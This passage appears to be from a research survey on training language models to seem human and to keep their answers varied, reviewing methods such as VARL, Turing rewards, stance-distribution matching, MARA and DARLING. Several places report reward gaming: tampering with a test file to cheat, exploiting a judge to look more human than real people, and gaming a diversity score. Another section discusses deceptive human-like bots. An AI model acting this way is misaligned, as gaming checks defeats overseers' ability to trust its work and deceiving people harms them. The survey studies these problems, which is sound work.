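HL16Q rates one conversation at a time, so it can't penalise a model for playing every patient the same way. After training, the Qwen model's ratings varied less on brevity, follow-up questions, staying on topic and direct answers about itself, but more on slang and references to recent activity. Hasan and colleagues call these observations inconclusive. This variation is across different patients, so it doesn't show whether repeated conversations with the same patient became more alike.

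The researchers say the models' overall performance was unaffected, but they tested for side effects only on two benchmarks of emotional intelligence. On EQ-Bench 3, a small Llama model rose from 34 to 47, and the Qwen model that people had tried fell from 55 to 52. Neither benchmark measures factual accuracy or general helpfulness, so the effect on quality is unknown. Accuracy is worth checking because the training favored brevity, and accuracy fell under Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty.

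### A discriminator that changes with the model

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, avoid a fixed list of traits. They train a second network, the discriminator, to tell example answers from the model's own, and keep retraining it as the model changes. The reward is

R = (1 if the answer passes the task's check, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer came from the examples. A wrong answer earns nothing however human it looks. The method, called VARL, therefore adds human-likeness to RLVR without paying for it in place of correctness.

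For an ideal discriminator,

D(z) = ρ(z) / [ρ(z) + π(z)]

Here z is a feature of the answer, ρ(z) is how often it occurs in people's answers, and π(z) is how often it occurs in the model's. Suppose the discriminator uses only tone, and 10% of human stories are ominous but 50% of the model's are. An ominous story gets a D of 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, and any other story gets 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. The ominous story would have to be almost four times as likely to pass the check to earn the same average reward. Unlike the scores from an ordinary reward model, this penalty would shrink if the model wrote fewer ominous stories and vanish once the proportions matched.

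Damani and colleagues compared VARL with plain RLVR on three tasks:

| Task | RLVR | VARL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python programs | Similar accuracy to VARL, but often rewrote the whole program | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as people's |
| Writing stories | Slightly higher win rate than VARL, but the least varied and least human-like stories | Win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, with much more variety than RLVR |
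| Solving arithmetic problems when the model can alter the test file | Cheated in over 96% of attempts | Cheated in about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% |

For stories, the check was whether a Gemini model preferred the generated story to a human one. GPT-5.5 judged the final comparisons and labelled the stories' genre, tone, pacing and other features. The 22% win rate is a large improvement, but the model still lost most comparisons, and no human readers took part. The discriminator prevented tendencies seen in RLVR's stories, more than half of which were ominous and about 30% overwritten. Overwriting was almost absent from the other methods' stories.

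Training with the discriminator alone kept the stories close to human ones but barely raised their win rate. Plain SFT on the human stories lowered the win rate because the model fell into repetitive loops. A KL penalty could not replace the discriminator. With the strongest penalty tested (β = 0.01), RLVR's stories were less human-like than VARL's, and RLVR's cheating rate stayed above 96%.

In the arithmetic task, OpenAI's o4-mini, rather than people, wrote the examples, and 10% of them contained cheating. The discriminator pushes a model to resemble the examples, whatever their source. Cheating briefly became common around step 30 of training and then almost disappeared, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. Damani and colleagues do not claim that the method will always prevent such behaviour.

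The result also depends on the discriminator's input. When given whole stories, the discriminator relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short during training. The researchers therefore gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead. That made training steadier, but the discriminator can't penalise a habit that the descriptions leave out. If they omitted the setting, for example, it couldn't penalise the model for repeatedly using lighthouses.

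The gain in variety may also be limited to differences across prompts. The discriminator had only one human story per prompt, so it could learn that the model writes too many ominous stories overall, but not how much people's responses to a single prompt would vary. The variety measure used 200 stories from a test set of 200 prompts, so it probably reflects diversity across prompts rather than within one.

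### A judge who compares each reply with a real one

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a model to play the user, so that developers can test assistants on simulated people. Centaur learned to predict people's choices in experiments, whereas this model writes messages that a particular person might have sent. A judge, a large Qwen model, reads the person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one generated. It gives a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the generated one is). The reward is

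r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The score is capped at 5 because early versions learned to seem more human to the judge than the real users did. The cap limits this problem but doesn't remove it, because a score of 5 still earns more (0.67) than a score of 4 (0.50), where the judge can't tell the replies apart.

Wang and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on real messages with SFT, then compared two rewards. One was the Turing reward and the other was for saying roughly what the user had said. They showed 360 people pairs of replies and asked which one the real user had written. The table gives how often they chose the model's reply, with a margin of error of about 5 points:

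| Training | Conversations with chatbots | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 49% | 41% |
| SFT, then reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| SFT, then Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

A score of 50% is ideal for a simulator. In the chatbot conversations, imitation alone had already reached 50%, and the Turing reward pushed the model past it. On Reddit, there was a gap to close, and both the Turing reward and the reward for similar content closed it. The Turing reward had a clearer advantage when the judge was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was usually at least as accurate as the human raters. Wang and colleagues treat the human study as a check on broad trends, especially for Reddit, where people found the task harder.

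The Turing reward did not reduce the quality that matters for a simulator, since the model trained with it matched the content of real replies about as well as the model trained for similarity. Although GPT-5 is far more capable than the untrained Qwen model, it seemed hardly more human, because it wrote long, hedged replies like an assistant's. A simulator that received only a summary of the person's traits seemed almost as human as one that also saw their past messages, but it matched the content of their replies less well. A judge can therefore find a reply human because of its manner even if the person would not have sent that message.

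A model trained against a judge may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. GPT-5 did better than the human interrogators on the HAL transcripts, but smaller judges did little better than guessing, and some did worse. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, AI examiners were right only 47% of the time.

### Comparing the three signals

| | Trait score (HAL) | Discriminator (VARL) | Judge (Turing reward) |
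|---|---|---|---|
| Source of "human" | Weights fitted once to 557 games | Example answers, with constant retraining | The real person's reply to the same message |
| What can fool it | Exaggerating a few traits | Habits it is not shown | The judge's blind spots, such as trusting manner over content |
| Effect on quality | Unknown beyond emotional intelligence | Kept most of the gain from RLVR | Kept content close to the real reply |
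| Effect on diversity | Several traits varied less | More variety than RLVR, probably across prompts | Not among the qualities measured |

Of the three, only the discriminator lowers the reward for a behavior because the model overuses it. The judge accepts any plausible reply, so it allows more variety than rewarding a match with one real reply, but it doesn't reward the model for varying its replies. The trait score is the easiest to inspect, since a developer can see which habits it rewards, but it is also the easiest to exploit because its weights stay fixed while the model changes.

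Training with a discriminator is the best-supported way so far to get quality, human-likeness and variety together. The evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the method needs a usable check of correctness and thousands of examples. Damani and colleagues also had to work to keep the training stable.

### Deception and misplaced trust

A model that people can't tell from a human is useful to anyone who wants to deceive them. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models" and says they seem to be very good at it. Bergen mentions bots that could persuade people to hand over their social security numbers. Experience with chatbots may offer little protection, since participants who used them often or knew about language models weren't reliably better at spotting the machine. Participants were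 more accurate when they typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore its instructions, but few people do that in an ordinary conversation.

Jones and Bergen also warn that "counterfeit people" could displace real relationships and give the companies that run them influence over users' opinions. This objection applies even without fraud, because a lonely user may know that a companion is a program and still come to rely on it.

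The usual reply is that human-seeming models have legitimate uses. Hasan and colleagues name patient simulation and communication training, where the trainee knows that the patient is a program. They concede that nothing directly prevents others from using HAL for impersonation or manipulation, but argue that readable traits at least let researchers audit what a model is learning. An audit helps careful developers avoid introducing harmful traits by accident, but it does not stop dishonest developers, and the trained weights are public.

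Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to imitate a specific person is well suited to impersonating them. They say that their data are public or came from consenting people, that the benefits outweigh the risks, and that developers should add watermarks and build AI detectors. But a fraudster who runs the model can leave out the watermark. Detection may also get harder, because training a model against a discriminator or a judge resembles training it to evade a detector.

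Even users who know they are talking to a machine may trust it too readily, and none of the three training experiments measured trust. HL16Q rewards a model for admitting ignorance, but with a weight of only 0.12, less than a tenth of the weight on brevity. It gives more weight (0.34) to explaining choices with personal reasons, which suits a simulated patient but would encourage an assistant to invent a life it has not had. Such invention conflicts with the honesty Askell and colleagues asked of an assistant. The DumT experiment also gives little reason to expect users to like an assistant more for sounding human.

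## Representing many people rather than one speaker

A model can seem human in every conversation and still represent a population poorly. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to a yes-or-no survey question, and a researcher has a model play 100 respondents. If all 100 say yes, each answer is plausible on its own, since most people would say yes, but the simulated poll shows 100% yes instead of 60%.

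Checking simulated respondents one at a time favours a model that always gives the majority answer. If 60% of people answer yes to a poll question, a simulated respondent who always says yes agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. One who says yes with a probability of 60% agrees only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), although a hundred such respondents would come close to the real poll result. Training a model to pass as one believable person therefore does not make it vary as people do, and in HAL several traits varied less after training.

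### Simulated people who are too alike

Some companies sell "digital twins", language models that answer on behalf of particular people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins by putting each person's answers to more than 500 questions into the prompt. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the twins and the people they represented. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. The correlation measures how well the twins predicted which people would score higher than others.

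| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the model's answers without personal information than to the real people's answers. This fits the Psych-201 result that describing a participant barely improves prediction. Peng and colleagues did not compare base and tuned models, so their study can't show how much of the sameness comes from post-training.

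Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to the people it under-represents, but weighting can't add views that nobody in the sample holds. In the archive of simulated respondents used in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), extreme answers were often missing, so the method has to edit some respondents' scores to reach the spread that human studies reported.

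### Varied people or one inconsistent person

Answers can vary across a sample even if its members do not differ from one another. Suppose half the people in one group always associate luck with green and the other half always associate it with gold, while everyone in another group picks one of the two colours at random each time. Two people chosen at random are equally likely to disagree in either group, but only the first group contains people with different associations.

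In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) separated these cases by asking each simulated person twice. They used 199 words for which human participants had twice chosen the best-matching colour. For each word, they measured the distance between one person's two colours (internal variability) and between different people's colours (population variability). Their diversity score is the average gap between these two distances, divided by √2, and people scored 15.8.

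In another test, respondents answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model then grouped them by their pattern of answers and estimated the probability that a sample contained more than one concept of the same thing. For people, this probability was 43% for animals and 69% for American politicians.

The ten models had 7 billion parameters each and formed five pairs, with one model in each pair given an extra round of preference tuning. To simulate different people, Murthy and colleagues raised the temperature or put one of three texts before the question: a description of a person, an unrelated passage, or an unrelated passage with its words scrambled.

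No model matched people's diversity of colour associations, and the only models that matched it on concepts were a few without preference tuning. Preference tuning lowered the colour diversity score by about 0.5 on average and the probability of multiple concepts by about 8 percentage points. In the Gemma pair, however, tuning did not consistently reduce diversity. People's responses varied more about politicians than about animals, but the models' responses did not.

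A drop of 0.5 is small compared with the human score of 15.8, so preference tuning probably explains only a little of the shortfall in colours. Most of the comparison models had already gone through SFT, and the one true base model gave too many invalid answers to include, so the experiment provides little evidence about what SFT removed.

Unrelated and scrambled passages raised diversity more than descriptions of people did. The way the score is calculated may partly explain this. The formula Murthy and colleagues print takes the absolute gap for each participant before averaging, so both erratic answers and real differences between people can raise the score.

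### Where people agree and where they don't

A narrow model predicts a population well when the population is nearly unanimous. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice answers from large groups and had models predict the share choosing each option. Their score is

S = 100 × (1 − distance from prediction to people / distance from an even split to people)

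where distance is the total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. For the 60/40 question, an even split is off by 0.1 and a unanimous yes by 0.4, so unanimity scores −300. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the dataset's average distance, which avoids dividing by numbers close to zero.)

Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and turned negative at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is a split of roughly 76 to 24. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning directly raised the score by 6.5 points, probably through better instruction following, and lowered it by 1.7 points by making predictions less spread out.

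On average, the tuned models predicted populations better. But Hu and colleagues took the tuned models' predictions from written percentages, such as "Option A: 30%", and the base models' predictions from token probabilities. A model may be able to state a 60/40 split and still answer yes every time. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) used token probabilities for both kinds of model and found that the tuned model was further from the target distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons.

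### Defaults and steerability

Matching a population is only one way to represent many people. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) lists three, drawn from earlier work by Sorensen and others. A model can present a range of reasonable views in one answer (Overton pluralism), express each view as often as it occurs in the population (distributional pluralism), or adopt a particular view on request (steerable pluralism). The simulated poll needs distributional pluralism, but steerable pluralism is often enough for an assistant that serves one user at a time.

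Post-training can reduce steerability too. Sorensen and colleagues gave models examples from a particular source, such as one person's survey answers, and had them predict the next one. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary ability tests with examples in the prompt, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24, so tuned models had not simply become worse at using examples.

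Those were finished models whose training differed in many ways. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran the training themselves to separate two effects, default collapse and steerability loss. In default collapse, a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for any. In steerability loss, the model becomes worse at taking another perspective when told to.

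They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite values. The questions cover six dimensions from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's work on national cultures:

- hierarchy or equal standing
- the individual or the group
- predictability or flexibility
- achievement or care
- future benefits or present commitments
- indulgence or restraint

One question, for example, asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model towards each side of each dimension, in 12 runs. They kept all questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the other questions.

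A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer under both instructions, one for each side. The table shows Llama 3.1's results on unseen questions after SFT and after a further repair step described below. The last two rows come from a model judge that rated free-form answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Measure | Before training | After SFT towards one side | After the repair |
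|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default (7 = trained side) | 4.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Free-form steering (7 = requested side) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

The effects carried over to topics left out of training. On work and family questions, the models favoured the trained side 99% of the time and remained steerable on 1%. They had evidently learned a general leaning rather than a set of answers about travel or school.

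In free-form writing, the models' default position moved about 70% of the way from neutral to the end of the scale, although training had used only multiple-choice questions. Steerability fell much less than it did in multiple choice. When told to argue for the side that training opposed, the final models still averaged 5.1, down from 6.3 but on the requested side of neutral. The near-total loss of steerability in multiple choice therefore overstates what a user would notice in conversation.

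### Cannot recognise or will not follow

A model that ignores an instruction to take the other side may be unable to identify the answer that fits that side, or may identify it and still give its trained answer. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues described one side and asked the model which of the two answers expressed it, without requiring the model to adopt the view.

Recognition fell along with steerability, and on most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. On a smaller set, the model recognised the right answer but did not give it. Dierking and colleagues conclude that the first kind of failure ("can't") explains much more of the loss in steerability than the second ("won't").

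The test may not cleanly separate lost knowledge from a strong habit of choosing the trained answer, because the two would look the same in its results. A model that guessed at random would be scored as recognising both sides on 25% of questions, and one that always picked its trained answer would score zero. The trained models scored 11%, which suggests that they often gave the trained answer whatever the question was. The free-form results suggest that they still had much of the knowledge.

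An attempt to repair the collapsed models supports this reading. Dierking and colleagues trained them only to recognise which answer matched a described side. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% after a small number of updates, too few to teach the values from scratch, while the default mostly stayed where it was after SFT. They caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so part of the gain may be transfer between similar tasks. The repair also had side effects that varied by run. The default fell to 35% in one run, and only 21% of free-form answers were usable in another.

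A replication on political survey questions weakens the evidence for a link between recognition and steering. SFT towards one party's position lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

### Should the default be narrow?

The argument for a narrow default is that it makes a model reliable. Many users give no context and still need a sensible answer, and developers want dangerous answers to be unlikely in any sample. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default as a fallback if users can override it. Their example is an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan.

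Against this, training can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. In the standard reward model, the reward gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer yes, the gap is log 1.5. With an evenly split reference model, the odds of yes in the target distribution are then

exp(log 1.5 / β) = 1.5^(1/β)

At β = 1, the target reproduces the 60/40 split. At β = 0.1, the odds of a yes are about 58 to 1, so 98% of answers are yes. At the same β, a 55/45 majority for yes becomes 88%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse.

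Dierking and colleagues tested this with RLHF by reversing the preference on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. The table shows how often the trained model favoured the majority's side on unseen questions. (Their own β is the inverse of the one here.)

| Raters | Strong KL penalty (β = 0.2) | Weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 52% | 92% |
| 75/25 | 58% | 93% |
| 55/45 | 47% | 70% |

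Under a weak penalty, a quarter of the raters had no visible influence. These figures measure only which answer is more likely, so a model that gave the majority's answer 75% of the time on every question would score 100%. But the typical reward gaps in the 75/25 case were at least 0.03. At β = 0.001, gaps of that size put practically all of the target's probability on the preferred answer.

Steerability can reconcile the two positions, because a model with a narrow default can still serve the minority if it changes its answer when they say what they want. After DPO training at β = 2, GPT-4.1 mini's default answers collapsed almost completely, but it stayed steerable on more than 80% of questions. At β = 0.05, steerability fell below 25%. Default answers alone would have shown little difference between the two settings.

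In the RLHF runs, however, free-form steerability fell with longer training, not with a weaker penalty (lower β). The models trained with the weakest penalty ended up among the most steerable.

Steerability also helps only people whose views have been given to the model. Someone who states no view gets the default answer, including the considerations it mentions. A survey researcher could instruct 60 simulated respondents to favour yes and 40 to favour no, but would need to know the poll result beforehand. An existing method instead uses a separate model for each group, such as Democrats and Republicans, and weights the models by the groups' known shares. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this method assumes each model represents its group well, which is hard to test.

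Steerability is also in tension with safety, because a model that adopts any view on request will adopt harmful ones. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether companies can offer very steerable models while keeping safety constraints.

### Rewarding quality with a fixed mix of views

For users who state no view, the default itself has to change if several views are to appear. Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose a target mix q, which says how often each viewpoint should appear on questions where variety is wanted. Training then maximises

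average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − γ KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the mix of viewpoints in the model's answers, and γ sets how strongly training holds p to the target. The new penalty depends only on how often each viewpoint appears. Within a viewpoint, the best solution therefore keeps the same relative probabilities as ordinary RLHF, so the reward can still favour the better arguments for yes and the better arguments for no. The share of viewpoint s becomes

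p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1 − α) × q(s)^α, with α = γ / (β + γ)

where p_RLHF(s) is its share under ordinary RLHF. Take the 60/40 raters again, with an evenly split reference model, a target mix of 60/40 and γ = 1:

| β | Share of yes, ordinary RLHF | Share of yes, with the target mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 68% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 69% |

The minority view keeps about 31% of the answers however small β gets. A larger reward gap or a smaller γ would reduce that share.

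In the practical version, stance-distribution matching (SDM), a language model judge identifies which questions involve the chosen dimension and rates each answer on a seven-point scale between the dimension's two sides. SDM tracks recent ratings and adds log(target share / current share) to an answer's reward, so the reward for a stance falls as it becomes too common. The discriminator in VARL works on the same principle.

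Dierking and colleagues tried SDM in two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target mix for another:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded side | Achievement | Indulgence |
| Probability of the rewarded side | 43% → 97% | 82% → 91% |
| Dimension with a target mix | Hierarchy or equality | Individual or group |
| KL divergence from the target mix | 0.58 → 0.24 | 1.12 → 0.67 |

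In both runs the reward worked, and the other dimension moved towards its target without reaching it. The second run improved less, partly because many questions about the individual and the group also involve indulgence, so the two goals pulled the same answers in different directions. The evidence is preliminary because the same judge guided the training and scored the results, and Dierking and colleagues have not yet tested whether SDM preserves steerability.

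SDM also matches the mix of answers across all relevant questions together rather than for each one. A model could meet the target by answering yes to every user on one question and no to every user on another. Dierking and colleagues argue that the overall proportions are what matter in deployment, but they would not be enough for the researcher with 100 simulated respondents and one survey question.

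Someone also has to choose how much weight each view gets. An equal split gives a fringe view as much weight as a common one, while matching the population leaves small minorities barely represented. Spectrum Tuning, a method from Sorensen and colleagues' paper of the same name, avoids setting proportions by hand. It trains a base model on many recorded answers from each source, so it reproduces whatever proportions those answers have. On new datasets, it came closer to the real distribution than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons and was worse in one. However, its models were generally less capable than ordinary instruction-tuned ones.

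## Changing the training to keep variety

Stance-distribution matching works only if a developer can name the viewpoints in advance. Nobody can list all the good openings for a story, so researchers have looked for ways to keep answers varied without one. Some methods adjust the rewards to broaden the target distribution, some reward answers that differ from one another, and some change the text just before the answer.

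### Raising the reward of unlikely answers

A good answer that the reference model rarely writes stays rare in the RLHF target unless its reward is higher than that of common answers. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues work out how much higher it must be. Two answers a and b are equally likely in the target when

r(b) − r(a) = β [log π_ref(a) − log π_ref(b)]

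One of their simulations has two good answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1. The reference model gives the first a log-probability of −4.05 (about 1.7%) and the second −5.95 (about 0.26%). The rewards differ by 0.25 and the log-probabilities by 1.9, so the answers are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the first answer was more common at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

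A developer could choose β to balance two answers, but one value will rarely balance three or more. MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation) therefore leaves β alone and changes the rewards. For each batch of sampled answers, the algorithm

1. marks as good every answer whose reward reaches a threshold
2. picks as the anchor, z, the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model
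3. replaces the reward of each good answer y with r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]
4. continues with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The table applies this to the three answers used earlier, with β at 0.1 and a threshold of 1.0:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Original reward | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Target probability | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
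| Reward with MARA | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Target probability with MARA | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

MARA ignores differences in quality above the threshold, so the second answer loses its slight advantage. The threshold therefore determines how much quality a developer gives up for variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a simple task, in which a small Qwen model had to produce either 1 or 2 in the right format. Under ordinary training, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one run. With MARA, it gave both about equally often in many runs.

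The evidence from chat is weaker. Another small Qwen model gave 4.0 distinct kinds of answer per test prompt before it was trained on real users' requests, 3.9 after training with an ordinary method, and 4.1 and 4.6 after training with two versions of MARA. The standard error was about 0.25, so only the larger gain clearly exceeds the noise, and the ordinary method had removed little variety. But a second reward model, not used in training, scored both MARA versions higher than the ordinary one.

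MARA also equalises probability across good texts rather than across ideas. If one idea has a thousand good wordings and another has ten, the target makes the first idea a hundred times as likely as the second. Something similar may have happened in one drug-design test, where MARA found more high-scoring molecules than a standard method (6,834 against 6,569), but they covered fewer structurally distinct groups (59 against 67).

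### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which adjusts rewards according to how often the trained model currently produces each solution, instead of using the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and reaches solution A six times and solution B twice, both correct. Dividing each reward of 1 by the solution's share of the answers, 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, gives 1.33 for A and 4 for B. B continues to receive the larger reward until the two solutions are equally common. A minimum share prevents very rare solutions from receiving extremely large rewards.

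In the simplified setting that Sinha and colleagues analyse, training settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward:

pᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)

The three answers in the table would get probabilities of 0.32, 0.35 and 0.32, so the better one would be slightly more likely. The rule suits RLVR, where wrong answers get zero reward and therefore zero probability, but it suits reward models less well because their scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score leaves the ordinary RLHF target unchanged, but under this rule it would change rewards of 1 and 0 to 11 and 10, giving the bad answer a probability of 48%.

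Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with a known, finite list of correct solutions. The table shows the share of those solutions that the trained model found, compared with GRPO, the standard algorithm they modified:

| Puzzle | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams that fit some data | 16% | 44% |
| 3D shapes that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
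| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 10% | 61% |

The gains are large but depend on the settings. On the causal puzzles, the model found 18% of the solutions when trained with four answers per question and 44% with sixteen. With the same minimum share, it found 26% with thirty-two answers and 42% with sixty-four, so using more answers per question does not reliably help.

The method also needs outcomes that repeat, so that a program can count them. Two stories almost never have the same text, so using the method for stories would require a rule for when two count as the same.

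### Weakening the pull of the reference model

A third way to broaden the target is to flatten the reference model's preferences. In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) look for the most varied distribution whose average reward is at least that of ordinary RLHF. If they also limit the distance from the reference model, the solution has the form

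π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^κ × exp(r(y)/b)

where κ lies between 0 and 1 and b plays the role of β. Typicality bias raises the exponent on π_ref above 1, so this change works against it. The settings they used imply a κ of about 0.71. For three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the target would be 0.45, 0.31 and 0.23.

A second version removes the reference model from the target. Pan and colleagues compared it with ordinary preference tuning on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions, using four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Models given ordinary tuning scored 37 to 42 on a combined measure of variety in wording, meaning and grammar, and those trained with the second version scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher. Quality, as judged by GPT-4o, was also slightly higher for all four models.

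Without the reference model, the target gives the same probability to every text with the same reward, including strange texts that the reward model overrates. This test may not reveal that risk, because brief training that starts from a good chat model may never reach such texts, but longer training could.

### Rewarding answers that differ in meaning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier to decide whether two answers amount to the same thing. Their method, DARLING, has the chat model write eight answers to each prompt and groups the equivalent ones. The reward is

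quality × share of the other answers that fall outside this answer's group

In one example, two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these differs from two of the three other jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3. The remaining two jokes differ from all the others and keep their full score.

Two Llama chat models were trained on 10,000 real user requests. AlpacaEval measures quality as a win rate adjusted for length, with GPT-4o as the judge. NoveltyBench counts how many different answers a model gives to the same prompt.

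| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before this training | 31.9% | 5.3 |
| With GRPO | 48.7% | 2.1 |
| With DARLING | 55.2% | 5.5 |
| Llama 70B before this training | 44.6% | 3.0 |
| With GRPO | 73.3% | 2.3 |
| With DARLING | 80.4% | 4.3 |

DARLING appears to improve both quality and diversity, but it also drops a step from GRPO. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which magnifies tiny differences between nearly equal answers. When Li and colleagues made only this change to GRPO, removing the division, the 8B model's win rate rose to 52.6% and its number of different answers to 2.3. More than half of the gain in quality therefore came from dropping the division. The gain in variety needed both changes, since DARLING with the division reached only 3.4 different answers.

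One of their examples also shows a drawback that the scores don't reflect. A user asks for a single shop to try for a leather wallet and says no explanation is necessary. The original 70B model replies "Amazon" all four times. The DARLING version suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with reasons the user did not want.

On competition mathematics, where the quality score is 1 or 0, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING had a single-attempt accuracy of 26.9%, compared with 23.4% when trained with GRPO. The share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts was 61.0% with DARLING and 53.4% with GRPO. Variety probably helps because a model that tries several approaches during training finds more correct solutions to learn from.

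### Multiplying or adding

Multiplication makes it hard to earn a reward with nonsense. The next table shows three invented answers, with quality and diversity on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Sum with diversity doubled | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and common | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.18 |
| Good and unusual | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.80 | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| Nonsense | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 2.05 | 0.05 |

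Adding the quality and diversity scores rewards diversity equally, whatever the answer's quality. Unusual nonsense can then score almost as high as a good but common answer, and higher if diversity counts double. Multiplying the scores instead gives a low-quality answer little credit for extra diversity. Doubling the diversity score then doubles every product, so the ranking does not change.

The protection is incomplete, because a mediocre but unusual answer with a quality of 0.3 and a diversity of 1 would score 0.30 and beat the good common one. It also works only if quality is never negative. If a reward model gives two bad answers a quality of −2 each, the common one, with a diversity of 0.2, would score −0.4 and the unusual one, with a diversity of 1, would score −2, so the chat model would learn to repeat its bad answers.

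Adding quality and diversity instead of multiplying them can make little difference. When Li and colleagues put the two on the same scale and added them, the 8B model's win rate was 53.2%, compared with 55.2% with multiplication, and it gave 5.2 different answers instead of 5.5. They chose multiplication mainly because it doesn't require setting weights.

The choice of diversity measure mattered more. When word sequences replaced the classifier as the measure, the chat model's count of different answers fell to 3.6. In mathematics, the model learned to earn the diversity reward by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Multiplying the diversity reward by the quality score did not prevent this, presumably because the quality score depended only on the final answer.

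### A bonus for unfamiliar text

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), describes a method that adds a bonus to the usual reward token by token. A small network predicts how the reference model's internal state will change when the chat model adds its next token, and a larger prediction error gives a larger bonus. The small network keeps learning, so a continuation gets a smaller bonus as it becomes familiar. A token gets no bonus if it was the most likely choice, because picking it involves no exploration.

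Sun and colleagues trained four models to summarise Reddit posts and drew ten summaries of each post. They report large gains over RLHF, such as 40% more distinct word sequences for the smallest Llama model. Comparing their scores with the SFT model's shows how much of the variety lost in RLHF the bonus recovered:

| Model | Variety of wording recovered | Variety of meaning recovered | Reward score, RLHF → with bonus |
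|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 37% | 18% | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Gemma 7B | 8% | 6% | 2.02 → 2.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 8% | 1.14 → 1.17 |
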